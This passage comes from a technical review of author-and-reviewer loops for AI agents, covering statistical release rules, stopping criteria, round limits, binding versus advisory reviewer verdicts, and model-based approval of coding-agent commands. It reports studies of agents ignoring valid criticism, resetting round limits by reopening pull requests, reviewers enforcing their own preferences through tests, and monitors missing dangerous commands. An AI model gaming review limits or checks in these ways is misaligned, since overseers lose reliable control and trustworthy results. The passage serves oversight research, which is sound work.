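which is positive only if $b<\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. If a revision fixes 40% of unsound drafts and breaks 10% of sound ones, the break-even point is 0.80. Revising a draft that is 60% likely to be sound raises its chances to 70%, but revising one that is 90% likely to be sound lowers them to 85%.

The break-even point can differ greatly between settings. Wu and colleagues had small models answer and revise school mathematics problems. In a favourable setting, where the break-even point was 0.954, five compulsory revisions raised the share of correct answers from 74.0% to 87.5%. In a deliberately hostile setting, where a mismatched prompt misled the revising model, five rounds reduced the share from 70.0% to 11.6%. Revisions there made a correct answer wrong on 55% of the problems, and the reviewer's majority vote accepted 24% of these harmful revisions.

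The method estimates $b$ from eight reviewer votes per round and stops when another revision no longer looks worthwhile. In the hostile setting it reached 72.2% after an average of 0.72 revisions. That is far better than revising five times, but not clearly better than keeping the first answer.

The method also needs a reviewer that can tell good work from bad. With one reviewer that barely could, the share of correct answers fell from 80.3% at the start to 22.3% at the end. A more cautious rule, which keeps the existing draft unless a revision wins at least five more of the eight votes than the draft, ended with 79.3% correct.

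A draft that isn't worth revising may still not be good enough to accept. Suppose the break-even point is 80%, the draft is 85% likely to be sound, and the stakes require 95%. Another revision would probably make the draft worse, but accepting it would be too risky. The workflow should get better evidence or pass the decision to a person.

### Accumulating evidence before release

Cho and Sun propose a statistical rule for releasing work after any number of rounds. It needs only the scores the reviewer gives successive drafts, so a developer can add it to an existing system without retraining the author or the reviewer.

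The developer first builds a pool of convincing failures. The same author and reviewer work through a set of practice tasks, and a stricter check, such as a larger set of tests, identifies the drafts that are wrong. The developer keeps the wrong drafts with the highest scores. If the pool holds $n$ scores $R_1,\dots,R_n$, and a new draft scores $S_t$ in round $t$, its p-value is

$$p_t=\frac{1+\#\{i:R_i\ge S_t\}}{n+1}.$$

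A small $p_t$ means few of the convincing failures scored as high as this draft. A high score is weak evidence that a draft is correct if wrong drafts often get the same score.

The method then combines the rounds in an e-process. This is a running measure of evidence that starts at 1 and, if the system can't do the task, doesn't grow on average from one round to the next. It behaves like the money of a gambler who plays at fair or unfavourable odds. The gambler may get lucky, but the chance of ever turning $1 into $10 is at most 10%. After each round, the method multiplies the evidence by a factor that is larger for smaller p-values:

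$$E_t=E_{t-1}\,f(p_t),\qquad E_0=1,\qquad \int_0^1 f(u)\,du\le 1.$$

It releases the current draft as soon as $E_t$ reaches $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is now the acceptable risk of a false release. If the evidence hasn't reached this level by the last permitted round, the system abstains. Under the assumption described below,

$$P(\text{release}\mid\text{the system can't do the task})\le\alpha.$$

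The bound holds over all rounds together, so the system can check the evidence after each one. *E-valuator* (2025) also uses e-values, which an e-process multiplies together, to make checks of agents' work more reliable.

The guarantee covers only tasks the system can't do. On other tasks, the system may still release a wrong draft before it finds a right one. The proportion of releases that come from tasks it can't do also depends on how common those tasks are. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.10 and the system releases something on 77% of the tasks it can do. If it can't do a fifth of all tasks, those tasks account for at most 3.1% of releases. If it can't do half, they account for at most 11.5%.

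### A trace of two programming tasks

Cho and Sun tested the method on MBPP+, a set of short Python problems, with the small model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The model wrote ten programs for each problem, one after another. Each program's score was the share of 30 visible tests that it passed, and 70 hidden tests determined whether it was correct.

Of the 170 failures in the pool, 24 had passed all 30 visible tests, so even a perfect score gave a p-value of $25/171=0.146$ and multiplied the evidence by only 1.56. A score of 29 out of 30 gave a p-value of 0.216 and multiplied the evidence by 1.19. With $\alpha=0.10$, the evidence has to reach 10. The next table follows one task that the model solved and one that it never solved.

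| Round | Armstrong numbers: score | Correct? | Evidence | Matching patterns: score | Correct? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.867 | no | 0.9 | 0.967 | no | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.000 | yes | 1.5 | 0.967 | no | 1.4 |
| 3 | 1.000 | yes | 2.3 | 0.967 | no | 1.7 |
| 7 | 1.000 | yes | 13.6 (release) | 0.967 | no | 3.3 |
| 10 | | | | 0.967 | no | 5.5 (abstain) |

In the first task, the model had to recognise Armstrong numbers, such as 153, which equals the sum of the cubes of its digits. The model had a correct program by round 2, but the method didn't have enough evidence until round 7. In the second task, the model had to check whether a list of words follows a given pattern. It never found a correct program, and the method rightly abstained.

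However, the abstention in the second task depended on the ten-round limit. If the model had kept submitting programs with the same score, the evidence would have passed 10 in round 14 and the method would have released a wrong program. With $\alpha=0.20$, the evidence needs to reach only 5, and the method did release the wrong program in round 10.

This case shows how demanding the method's main assumption is. Cho and Sun assume that on an impossible task, the next draft is no more likely to reach any given score than a random member of the pool, regardless of earlier results. Only 36 of the 170 failures in the pool, or 21%, scored at least 0.967. After nine scores of 0.967 in a row, a tenth seems much more likely than 21%. An author that resubmits nearly the same program will get the same test results, and the method will count them as new evidence each time.

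The validity of the p-values also depends on which failures are in the pool. In a separate check on ten impossible tasks, 42% of the p-values were 0.20 or lower when Cho and Sun included every failure, regardless of score. Valid p-values would fall that low at most 20% of the time. When they included only the top-scoring 55% of failures, the figure was 11%. With so few tasks, the check can reveal a bad pool but can't prove that a pool is safe.

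Small departures from the assumption add up over a long cycle. If the distribution of p-values differs from the intended one by at most $\epsilon$ in each round, and a single round can multiply the evidence by at most $M$, the risk of a false release within $T$ rounds is at most

$$\alpha(1+M\epsilon)^T.$$

With $\alpha=0.10$, $M=4$ and ten rounds, a mismatch of 0.01 raises the limit from 10% to 14.8%, and a mismatch of 0.05 raises it to 62%. A team that changes its model, reviewer or type of task should therefore rebuild the pool.

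### How well the release rule worked

Cho and Sun compared their method with three others on 178 new tasks. The model found at least one correct program for 148 of these and none for the other 30. The "single score" rule releases a program as soon as one p-value falls to $\alpha$ or below. The "confidence" rule relies on how certain the model is of the words it generates. The "stable score" rule releases a program once two consecutive scores differ by at most one test and the later score is at least 0.8.

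| Rule | Released on unsolved tasks | Released on solved tasks | Wrong releases on solved tasks | Average round of release on solved tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-process, $\alpha=0.20$ | 3.3% | 80.4% | 0.0% | 4.3 |
| E-process, $\alpha=0.10$ | 0.0% | 77.0% | 0.0% | 6.3 |
| E-process, $\alpha=0.05$ | 0.0% | 74.3% | 0.9% | 7.2 |
| Single score, $\alpha=0.20$ | 6.7% | 99.3% | 2.7% | 1.4 |
| Single score, $\alpha=0.10$ | 0.0% | 0.0% | | |
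| Confidence | 76.7% | 78.4% | 12.1% | 2.0 |
| Stable score | 23.3% | 93.2% | 2.9% | 2.5 |

The single-score rule releases nothing at $\alpha=0.10$ because no score can give a p-value below 0.146. The e-process can combine several moderately good scores, so it releases a program on most of the tasks the model can solve. However, it needs a reasonably detailed score. With 10 visible tests instead of 30, it released nothing at $\alpha=0.10$ within ten rounds.

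Releasing no wrong programs on 30 unsolved tasks is encouraging, but the true false-release rate could still be nearly 10%. The choice between the rules also depends on how much harm a wrong release would do. At $\alpha=0.10$, the e-process released 114 correct programs and no wrong ones. The single-score rule at $\alpha=0.20$ released 143 correct programs and 6 wrong ones, in far fewer rounds. If abstaining does neither good nor harm, the e-process is the better choice only when a wrong release does more than about 4.8 times as much harm as a correct one does good. It would suit changes to a payment system better than drafts that a person will check anyway.

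### Stopping when the draft stops changing

Many systems stop when further rounds no longer change the work. Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, tested this on a pair of agents, a writer and a critic, that answered questions from several supplied passages. After each round, the full system stopped for the first of these reasons that applied:

1. The critic approved the draft.
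2. The draft had hardly changed in meaning for two rounds in a row.
3. A model acting as judge gave it no higher a quality score than the previous draft.
4. The system had reached its limit of six rounds.

To measure a change in meaning, a program turns each draft into a list of 384 numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings $e$ that point in similar directions, so the distance between successive drafts is

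$$d_t=1-\cos(e_t,e_{t-1}).$$

The second rule applies when this distance is below 0.06 twice in a row. When the writer had to say whether cypress and Ajuga are both genera, the distances were 0.144, 0.027 and 0.007, so the system stopped at the fourth draft.

Shrivastava generated all six drafts for each of 60 test questions and then applied every stopping rule to the same drafts, so differences between the rules can't come from luck in the drafts. The table compares each rule with always running six rounds, which scored 0.670 on a quality scale from 0 to 1.

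| Stopping rule | Average rounds | Change in tokens | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft only | 1.00 | −86% | +0.030 |
| Always three rounds | 3.00 | −53% | +0.001 |
| Meaning stops changing | 3.92 | −38% | −0.004 |
| Critic approves | 6.00 | 0% | 0.000 |
| All four rules together | 2.40 | +129% | −0.004 |
| Best draft in hindsight | 2.73 | +170% | +0.115 |

Stopping once a draft's meaning stopped changing between rounds saved 38% of the tokens at similar quality, although the test was too small to rule out a quality loss of 0.02. The full system ran fewer rounds than the six-round baseline but used more than twice as many tokens, because it called the judge after every draft. The critic's approval never ended a run early, so relying on it alone to decide when to stop would have saved no tokens.

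Keeping the first draft used the fewest resources and gave the highest quality of any rule a system could use in practice. Its advantage over six rounds of revision could be due to chance, but there was no sign that revision helped. The answers were short, and a long report might benefit more from several rounds.

Choosing the best draft in hindsight raised quality by much more than any stopping rule did. Shrivastava concludes that finding the best round matters more than deciding when to stop. Part of that gain is probably not real, because the same judge's scores were used both to select the best draft and to measure its quality. If all six drafts were equally good and the judge's scores had independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.09, picking the highest score would produce an apparent gain of about the same size. A second judge, or a person, could score the selected drafts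 to find out how much of the gain is real.

All these results come from one small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which wrote, criticised and judged the answers. A stronger critic might approve good drafts sooner, and a stronger judge might pick the best draft more reliably.

*AstroReview* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that revises and reviews abstracts of proposals for telescope time. The system stops after three rounds, or earlier if two successive drafts have a cosine similarity above 0.90 and their scores differ by less than one point. It requires both similar drafts and similar scores because either can occur by chance. Revisions are sometimes only superficial, and the reviewer sometimes repeats its score although the text has changed.

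These conditions detect when a cycle has stalled, but they don't show whether the work is good. A cycle will also stall if the draft has a fault that neither agent notices. In Cho and Sun's pattern-matching task, the stable-score rule released a wrong program after two rounds with the same high score.

A rising acceptance rate isn't good evidence of improvement either. In *AstroReview*, the share of proposals that the reviewer accepted rose from about 33% to 99% after one revision, while the average score fell by 0.99 points. Wang and colleagues interpret the narrower spread of scores as a sign that the revision had corrected basic weaknesses. But in a separate test, a single reviewer of the same kind wrongly passed about 42% of abstracts that the team had deliberately spoiled by deleting sentences, scrambling their order and making details vague. No independent reviewer judged the revised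 proposals, so the revisions may have satisfied this reviewer without making the proposals much better.

### Round limits, budgets and named end states

A cap on rounds, time or money ensures that a cycle ends even if every other rule fails. But reaching the cap is no evidence that the work is sound, and usually means that the reviewer has rejected every draft so far.

The earlier author can't do a fifth of its tasks. With a limit of three rounds, 4.0% of its released work is unsound if the workflow releases only drafts that the reviewer passed. About 17% of tasks reach the limit without a pass, and 99.6% of their final drafts are unsound. Releasing those drafts too would raise the unsound share of all released work to 20.6%. It would also let an author get anything released by resubmitting it until the rounds ran out.

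Some designs make this mistake easy. In the main example in Google's *Loop template workflow agent*, a guide for developers, a critic reviews a story and a second agent revises it. The cycle ends when the critic replies "No major issues found" or after five rounds. Either way, the latest draft is in the same field, so a later step that reads only this field can't distinguish an approved draft from an unapproved one. If the cycle ended at the five-round limit, the critic never reviewed the final draft, because each round ends with a revision. More flexible designs have since replaced this template in the Python and Go versions of Google's toolkit.

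Anthropic's toolkit for building agents distinguishes runs that finish from runs that hit a limit. An agent that reaches its limit on turns or spending returns a specific error, and one that runs out of attempts to produce output in the required format returns a different error. The field for the final result exists only if the run ended in "success". But "success" means only that the model finished its answer without requesting another tool, so a workflow that needs a reviewer's approval has to check for that approval separately.

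Macedo recommends five named end states:

- **Success:** the work passed its check.
- **No-op:** there was nothing to do.
- **Blocked:** the agent can't continue without something from outside.
- **Stalled:** further rounds are making no progress.
- **Exhausted:** the agent has used up its rounds or its budget.

An error or an exhausted budget never counts as success. Macedo examined 50 publicly shared designs for such cycles and found that 74% specified their end states. The designs came from a single catalogue, and Macedo didn't run them, so the figure doesn't show how often agents follow the rules in practice.

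Separate names help because each outcome calls for a different response. A blocked agent may need a password or a decision from the maintainer. A stalled one may need a different author or a clearer specification. If an exhausted one was close to finishing, someone could approve more rounds. Whoever takes over should get the reviewer's outstanding objections and all the drafts, since a late revision may have broken something that worked.

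A round limit also has to cover the whole task, including every pull request opened for it. If a coding agent can restart the count by closing a rejected pull request and opening a new one, two cycles of five rounds give a bad fix the same 40% chance of passing as one cycle of ten.

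## Should a reviewing agent's verdict be binding?

A round limit caps how many times a reviewer can reject a piece of work, but it doesn't determine what effect each rejection has. The author may be free to ignore it, or the reviewer's own version may be used directly. The same review can improve the result under one arrangement and make it worse under another.

### Four powers a reviewer can hold

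Suppose the coding agent has fixed the discount-code bug correctly, but the reviewing agent wrongly believes that an empty basket should lose its code. The table shows the effect of this mistake under each of four powers the reviewer might have, and what happens when the reviewer rightly objects to a bad fix.

| Power | What the reviewer can do | Wrong objection to a good fix | Right objection to a bad fix |
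|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | comment on the work | the author can keep the good fix | the author can keep the bad fix |
| Block on stated grounds | stop work that breaks a rule set in advance | the fix goes ahead, because no rule says that empty baskets lose their codes | the fix stops, but only if a rule covers the problem |
| Send back | require another attempt, for any reason | the author may resubmit the fix unchanged or ruin it | the author may repair the fix or fail again |
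| Replace | put its own version into use | the shop loses the good fix | the shop gets the reviewer's version, good or bad |

An organisation can grant the power to accept work without any of the last three, as GitHub lets administrators do with Copilot.

### Criticism that authors ignore

Agents often ignore correct criticism when they are free to do so. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Precise but Uncoupled*, compared two ways of handling criticism on 4,181 competition mathematics problems, with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in every role. In one design, a reviewer sends comments to a solver, which can keep its answer anyway. In the other, three agents discuss a shared answer and can submit it only if all three approve. When a criticism was correct, the answer changed 33.6% of the time with the separate reviewer and 93.5% with unanimous approval.

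Letting the solver ignore criticism also helped it keep correct answers. After a false alarm, the solver with a separate reviewer kept its correct answer 92% of the time, compared with 71% under unanimous approval. Unanimous approval still solved more problems overall (89.2% against 85.2%), although the separate reviewer's warnings were right more often. The designs differ in other ways too, and unanimous approval used about 50% more tokens, so making criticism binding may not explain the whole gap. A solver told to acknowledge each comment did worse, changing its answer in response to useful criticism only 17.5% of the time, perhaps because it could acknowledge a comment without acting on it.

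*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) tested reviewers that could send work back. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered each of 100 olympiad problems once, and several reviewers then judged the same answers. Gemini could revise each rejected answer once.

| Reviewer | Rejections | Wrong answers repaired | Correct answers spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
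| None | | | | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite itself | 59 | 9 | 3 | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 28 | 12 | 0 | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 52% |

Self-review rejected 18 of the 52 correct answers, but Gemini resubmitted 15 of them unchanged. It followed the criticism on the other three and got all three wrong. If it had followed the criticism on all 18 with the same result, accuracy would have fallen to 43%, below the result with no review. gpt-oss-20b rejected only one correct answer. The difference in final accuracy between these two reviewers could be due to chance, but the difference in false rejections is too large for that.

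An author agent that rarely acts on a reviewer's verdicts can therefore make a poor reviewer look safe. A team that measures only how often review spoils good work may give the reviewer more power, or pair it with an author that complies more often, and then see more good work spoiled.

Even non-binding advice can lead an agent to abandon a correct answer. In one example from *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 had to say which of two film directors came from the United States. On its own, it correctly chose W. D. Richter. After reading a teammate's analysis, it remarked that the teammate "oddly picks" Wayne Wang, then chose Wang "for consistency". This single example doesn't show how often such errors occur.

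### Doubting an answer and supplying a better one

A reviewer that only blocks work has to detect errors, but one that replaces work also has to correct them. Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, studied what happens when models change an answer, either while debating with other agents or while checking their own work. Across 14 combinations of model, test and method, the new answer was wrong 53–94% of the time. Fewer than 2% of the changes replaced a correct answer. So the models were usually right to doubt the answers they changed, but they most often replaced one wrong answer with another.

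The models tested included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are now old, and newer ones may correct more of the work they flag. Still, a reviewer's record of finding errors isn't enough to justify letting it replace work, and its replacements need to be tested separately.

### Broad override and the evidence gate

Ali (2026), in *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, measured what the power to replace does when the review itself stays the same. One agent proposes one of seven options, and a reviewer examines the proposal. Both have two duties in a fixed order. The choice must satisfy a binding rule, and among the options that do, it must be the best one. If $g(a)=1$ means that option $a$ satisfies the rule and $L(a)$ is the total loss it causes, the right choice is

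$$a^*=\arg\min_{a:\,g(a)=1}L(a).$$

A proposal $a_0$ is then in one of three states:

- Correct ($C$): it is the best permitted option, so $a_0=a^*$.
- Rule-breaking ($V$, for violation): it fails the binding rule, so $g(a_0)=0$.
- Permitted but not best ($U$): it satisfies the rule, but another permitted option is better.

The reviewer fills in a structured record with its recommendation, which may be to keep the proposal, and the figures relevant to the rule. Under "broad override", the recommendation becomes the final decision if a program can read the record. Under the "evidence gate", a program checks the record against the task data, and the recommendation replaces the proposal only if the record correctly shows that the proposal breaks the rule and that the replacement satisfies it. Otherwise, the original proposal stands.

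Suppose a city can spend at most 100 and must reach at least 60% of a protected group. Plan A costs 95, reaches 65% and brings a benefit of 80. Plan B costs 90, reaches 70% and brings a benefit of 70. Plan C costs 110, which is over budget. If the agent proposes A and the reviewer prefers B, broad override adopts B, while the evidence gate keeps A because A meets both requirements. If the agent proposes C and the reviewer recommends B, B is adopted under either policy. The gate ensures that the replacement meets the requirements, but not that it is the best plan, since A would bring a greater benefit than B.

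Ali used two families of synthetic tasks, each with 96 tasks. The portfolio tasks resemble this example, with a budget, a minimum coverage and a total benefit to maximise. In the spatial tasks, seven imaginary people have preferred positions on a policy map. The chosen policy must minimise the total weighted distance to all seven positions while staying within a set distance of one protected person's position. The reviewers were compressed versions of two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B. Each model reviewed every task with a proposal in each of the three states, which gave 288 reviews per model and family.

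The table shows the evidence gate's success rate minus broad override's, in percentage points. Success means ending with the best permitted option.

| Tasks | Model | Correct proposals | Rule-breaking proposals | Permitted but not best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Qwen | +88.5 | 0.0 | −2.1 |
| Spatial | Mistral | +88.5 | 0.0 | −6.3 |
| Portfolio | Qwen | +59.4 | −2.1 | −51.0 |
| Portfolio | Mistral | +40.6 | 0.0 | −87.5 |

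With either model, broad override spoiled 85 of the 96 correct spatial proposals, while the gate kept all of them. The rules determine the direction of the effects in the "correct" and "permitted but not best" columns, because a gate that only permits repairs of violations can neither spoil a correct proposal nor improve one that is merely permitted. The experiment measures the size of these effects, which depends on the reviewer.

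The spatial result is so extreme because the reviewers were very bad at the task. In the 288 spatial reviews, broad override ended with the best option 23 times for Qwen and 24 times for Mistral, or about 8%, compared with 14% for picking one of the seven options at random. When Ali had the models make their own proposals, nearly all the permitted but suboptimal proposals were the options closest to the protected person, as if the models had mistaken the binding rule for the whole goal. A reviewer that misreads the criteria in this way will consistently replace good decisions. In a simpler version, where only one option satisfied the rule, broad override spoiled only eight correct proposals out of 96 for Qwen and five for Mistral.

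On the portfolio tasks, Mistral was a useful reviewer. It turned 84 of the 96 permitted but suboptimal portfolios into optimal ones, but the gate blocked all 84 improvements.

### When the gate pays

Which rule is better overall depends on how often each kind of proposal occurs. If $\pi_s$ is the share of proposals in state $s$ and $\delta_s$ is the gate's effect in that state, the overall effect is

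$$\Delta=\pi_C\,\delta_C+\pi_V\,\delta_V+\pi_U\,\delta_U.$$

With equal shares of the three states in the portfolio tasks, this gives

$$\Delta_{\text{Qwen}}=\frac{59.4-2.1-51.0}{3}=+2.1,\qquad \Delta_{\text{Mistral}}=\frac{40.6+0.0-87.5}{3}=-15.6.$$

Qwen's figure is compatible with no effect (95% confidence interval −4.2 to 8.3), while Mistral's is clearly negative. However, Ali chose the equal shares for the experiment, and a real workflow will have different ones.

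A break-even point is more useful. Suppose no proposal breaks the rule, and a share $x$ of them is correct. For Qwen on portfolios, the gate gains 59.4 points on the correct ones and loses 51.0 on the rest, so it breaks even when

$$59.4\,x=51.0\,(1-x),\quad\text{that is,}\quad x=\frac{51.0}{59.4+51.0}=46.2\%.$$

The gate is better if the first agent is right more often than the break-even share. That share is 68.3% for Mistral, the stronger reviewer on these tasks. On the spatial tasks, it is only 2.3% for Qwen and 6.6% for Mistral. The case for letting a reviewer of fixed quality overrule the first agent at will gets weaker as the first agent improves.

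The models' own proposals on the spatial tasks provide a check on the formula. Qwen produced 8 correct, 14 rule-breaking and 74 permitted but suboptimal proposals, and Mistral produced 4, 3 and 89. Combined with the effects in the table, these shares give a predicted change in success from the gate of +5.8 points for Qwen and −2.1 for Mistral. The measured changes were +6.3 and −2.1. With Qwen, broad override was worse than no review because it corrected two decisions and spoiled seven correct ones.

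This measure of success treats a broken rule as no worse than a missed improvement. The gate also raised the share of final decisions that satisfied the rule, by 28.5 points for Qwen and 4.2 for Mistral on portfolios with equal shares. For Mistral, the gate therefore lowers success by 15.6 points while raising compliance by 4.2. That is worthwhile if the additional harm from breaking the rule is at least 3.7 times the harm from missing the best option. Breaking a legal spending limit might be that harmful, but missing an informal target probably wouldn't be.

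### Retain, replace or escalate

The original form required the reviewer to make a recommendation every time, which may have encouraged it to change proposals. Ali therefore ran another test on 48 of the spatial tasks, in which the reviewer had to retain the proposal, replace it or escalate. Under broad override, only an explicit "replace" now took effect. The table gives the number of proposals out of 48.

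| Outcome under broad override | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Correct proposal kept | 48 | 0 |
| Rule-breaking proposal replaced by a permitted one | 27 | 47 |
| Permitted proposal replaced by the best one | 0 | 30 |
| Permitted proposal replaced by a rule-breaking one | 0 | 5 |

The new form stopped Qwen from replacing correct proposals with incorrect ones, but Mistral still did this to every correct proposal. The form seems to have changed each model's default action without improving its judgement. Qwen retained all 96 proposals that satisfied the rule, whether or not they were the best, while Mistral replaced 94 of them. Neither model could distinguish a correct proposal from one that was merely permitted. Retaining by default does no harm when the proposal is correct, but Qwen also retained 19 of the 48 proposals that broke the rule.

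Both models copied all the figures correctly, so their mistakes were in using the evidence rather than reading it. Neither ever chose to escalate. Ali's experiment can't show why the defaults differ. The wording of the options, their position in the form and each model's training could all contribute.

Adding the evidence gate to this form changed nothing for Qwen. For Mistral, it saved all 48 correct proposals and prevented the five new violations, but it also blocked the 30 improvements. The gate restrained both models, but a team can't assume that a "retain" or "escalate" option will restrain a reviewer it hasn't tested.

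All of these results come from one author's work on two small models and synthetic tasks with seven listed options. The same model proposed and reviewed the natural proposals, so its errors were probably related. A more capable reviewer might spoil few correct proposals, which would make broad override more attractive. The gate also protects whatever its rule specifies, so an incomplete rule will protect bad decisions as reliably as good ones.

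Another limit is that the program behind the gate had the data to detect every violation itself, so the reviewer was needed only to suggest a repair. An evidence gate should be more useful where a violation is hard to find but easy to confirm, such as a bug that appears only after an unusual series of steps.

### The case for advice only

Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni (2026), in *Paper Pilot*, want model review to remain advisory. In their system for helping researchers write scientific papers, models may point out gaps, check consistency, classify claims and recommend changes. Only the "manuscript owner", the person accountable for the paper, can authorise its methods, claims and release. At one of the eight approval gates, called "reviewer override", the owner accepts or overrules the models' recommendations. The work can't pass this gate while a recommendation lacks support or the owner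 suspects that the reviewer's standards have drifted.

Jha and colleagues fear that a model's standards will shift over time, that its biases are systematic and that it may be overconfident. They also worry that a reviewing model will promote a weak claim because another model has phrased it persuasively. As Ali's spatial tasks show, systematic bias is a strong reason for caution about replacement in particular, because a reviewer with the power to replace applies the same mistake to every case it sees.

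The evidence for the system itself comes from Jha and colleagues, who asked two OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2, to write literature reviews that required citations on topics the supplied papers didn't cover. Without special rules, a model fabricated up to 25% of its citations. The models fabricated none when the rules restricted citations to the supplied papers and told the models to mark gaps. This supports strict rules about evidence, but the test involved no reviewing model or human approval, so it can't show that advisory review works better than binding review.

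Advice also has a drawback that this position tends to understate. Yang and colleagues' solver ignored about two-thirds of the correct criticism it received. If the person in charge has to enforce every valid objection, the workflow can move only as fast as that person reads.

### The case for binding verdicts on provable violations

Afoud and Wu (2026), in *VReAct*, argue that a check should be binding and that a separate program should enforce it, so that the agent can't continue after a rejection. They distinguish model judges from deterministic gates, which are fixed tests in ordinary code. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) makes the same distinction and adds that people can reproduce and audit a gate's result, unlike another model's opinion.

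In a pilot with Llama 3.1 8B on five questions that each needed several searches, deterministic gates produced eight of the nine corrections. A model that judged plans rejected all five it saw, often because the plan didn't guarantee that two things were the same. No plan can guarantee what a search will find, so no revision could have met that objection. The system then worked without a plan and answered four of the five questions. Only one of the 12 runs that followed a plan succeeded, so the unreasonable rejections happened to help. The pilot illustrates the danger of making such objections binding, but it included too few questions to measure how common they are.

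A system that combines both kinds of check needs a rule for when they disagree. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that repeatedly rewrites a model's instructions to improve its work on contracts, compliance and code. One model drafts each change, and another can reject it but can't write or apply changes. A mechanical rejection always overrides the reviewing model's approval. After applying a change, the system reruns its tests and undoes the change if the pass rate has fallen.

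Over about 50 rounds, Wahi's system logged 13 automatic rejections and reversals. In six of these, the reviewing model had approved a change that then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. The six changes had also passed the mechanical checks on the text, so only running the tests exposed the problem. The reviewing model's verdict is more than advice, since a rejection sends a change back, but a change it approves must still pass the tests.

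Mechanical checks can be wrong too. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026), a checker harmed the work of leading models only when it flagged values that were already correct. An outdated reference convention caused these false flags, and a rerun with corrected reference values reduced harmed results across all models from seven to two. Wahi found that the model drafting changes was told it could add up to three new examples, while the program rejected any change with more than one. A blocking rule therefore needs someone to maintain it, and whoever submits work needs to know the rule.

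Blocking an error doesn't ensure that the right value takes its place. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) placed numeric checks between the agents in a chain running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The checks intervened 266 times and rejected a correct value only once, but in 87 cases (32.7%) the next agent dropped the wrong number without inserting the correction. It makes sense to let a program insert the right value directly when it has both that value and proof of the error.

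The evidence therefore favours giving a reviewer different powers for different objections. A reviewer can safely block work if a program confirms that it breaks an agreed rule, and can safely replace the work if the program can also confirm the repair. Objections that rest on the reviewer's judgement should be advisory, or at most send the work back to an author who may resubmit it unchanged. Ali suggests, but hasn't tested, a similar mixture in which improvements that no rule requires go to a person or a further vote.

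In the bug fix, the reviewing agent could support its objection with a test that enters a discount code, adds a shirt and checks the price. A program can run the test, and a failure can block the merge. But the failure shows that the fix violates a requirement only if the maintainer has already decided that the customer should get the discount. If the reviewer may also choose the expected price, it can write a test that fails whenever the code doesn't match its own preference.

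## What changes when a model replaces the person who signs off?

When a reviewing agent's verdict is too weak to be binding, the usual remedy is to ask a person, which helps only if that person notices what is wrong. Coding agents used to ask for permission before running most commands, so their users had to make such decisions all day. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both released systems in which a second model decides instead of the user. Its approval isn't a sign-off, since no person gives it. Whether it makes the work safer depends on how well people judged these requests before.

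### One dangerous command among routine prompts

In manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, shows the user a permission prompt before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a trial of how well people answer these prompts. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which never ran.

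The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). Auto mode, in which a model approves or blocks actions, blocked 937 of them (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the testers and auto mode disagreed, which gives the full breakdown of their decisions.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both a tester and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode stopped alone. If the testers had caught auto mode's misses at the same rate as dangerous commands in general, they would have caught about 16 instead of six. A distracted person is therefore a weak second check on a model, because they mostly catch what the model would have caught anyway.

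The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's refusal rate stayed the same. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop, because the testers who had long sessions may have been less careful from the start.

The gap between 13.6% and 89% is far too large to be chance, but how it would carry over to ordinary work is less clear. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a bad approval couldn't destroy their own code or data, so they may have been less careful than usual, though knowing they were being evaluated should have made them more careful. Each tester faced only one dangerous command, and Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands the trial used. If there were only a few, the 89% depends heavily on which ones they were. Anthropic also doesn't report false-rejection rates for the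 trial.

The trial also compared auto mode with people who were clicking through a stream of prompts. It shows that auto mode is better than the review people tend to give when a tool constantly interrupts them, but not that it is better than careful review. Someone who reads every command carefully would presumably catch far more than 13.6%.

### Approving commands but rejecting plans

According to Anthropic, users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. When a user asks for a plan, the agent explores the project and proposes changes. It normally can't edit the source code until the user agrees.

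The 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfect approver would also approve 97% of the commands if 97% were harmless. Rejecting a plan doesn't necessarily mean that the user has spotted a danger either, since a safe plan may solve the wrong problem. According to Anthropic's documentation, a user who rejects a plan can stay in planning mode and tell Claude what to change, so many of the rejections are probably revision requests.

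Still, the contrast suggests that people pay more attention to a plan than to a single command, and with good reason. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of research and products, points out that most approval prompts show a raw command on one line, which tells the user very little. Plans and side-by-side views of changed code tell the user much more. In the discount-code example, the maintainer might read in a plan that the shop will discard the code when the basket is empty, and could object at once. The commands for editing files and running tests would not make the problem so obvious.

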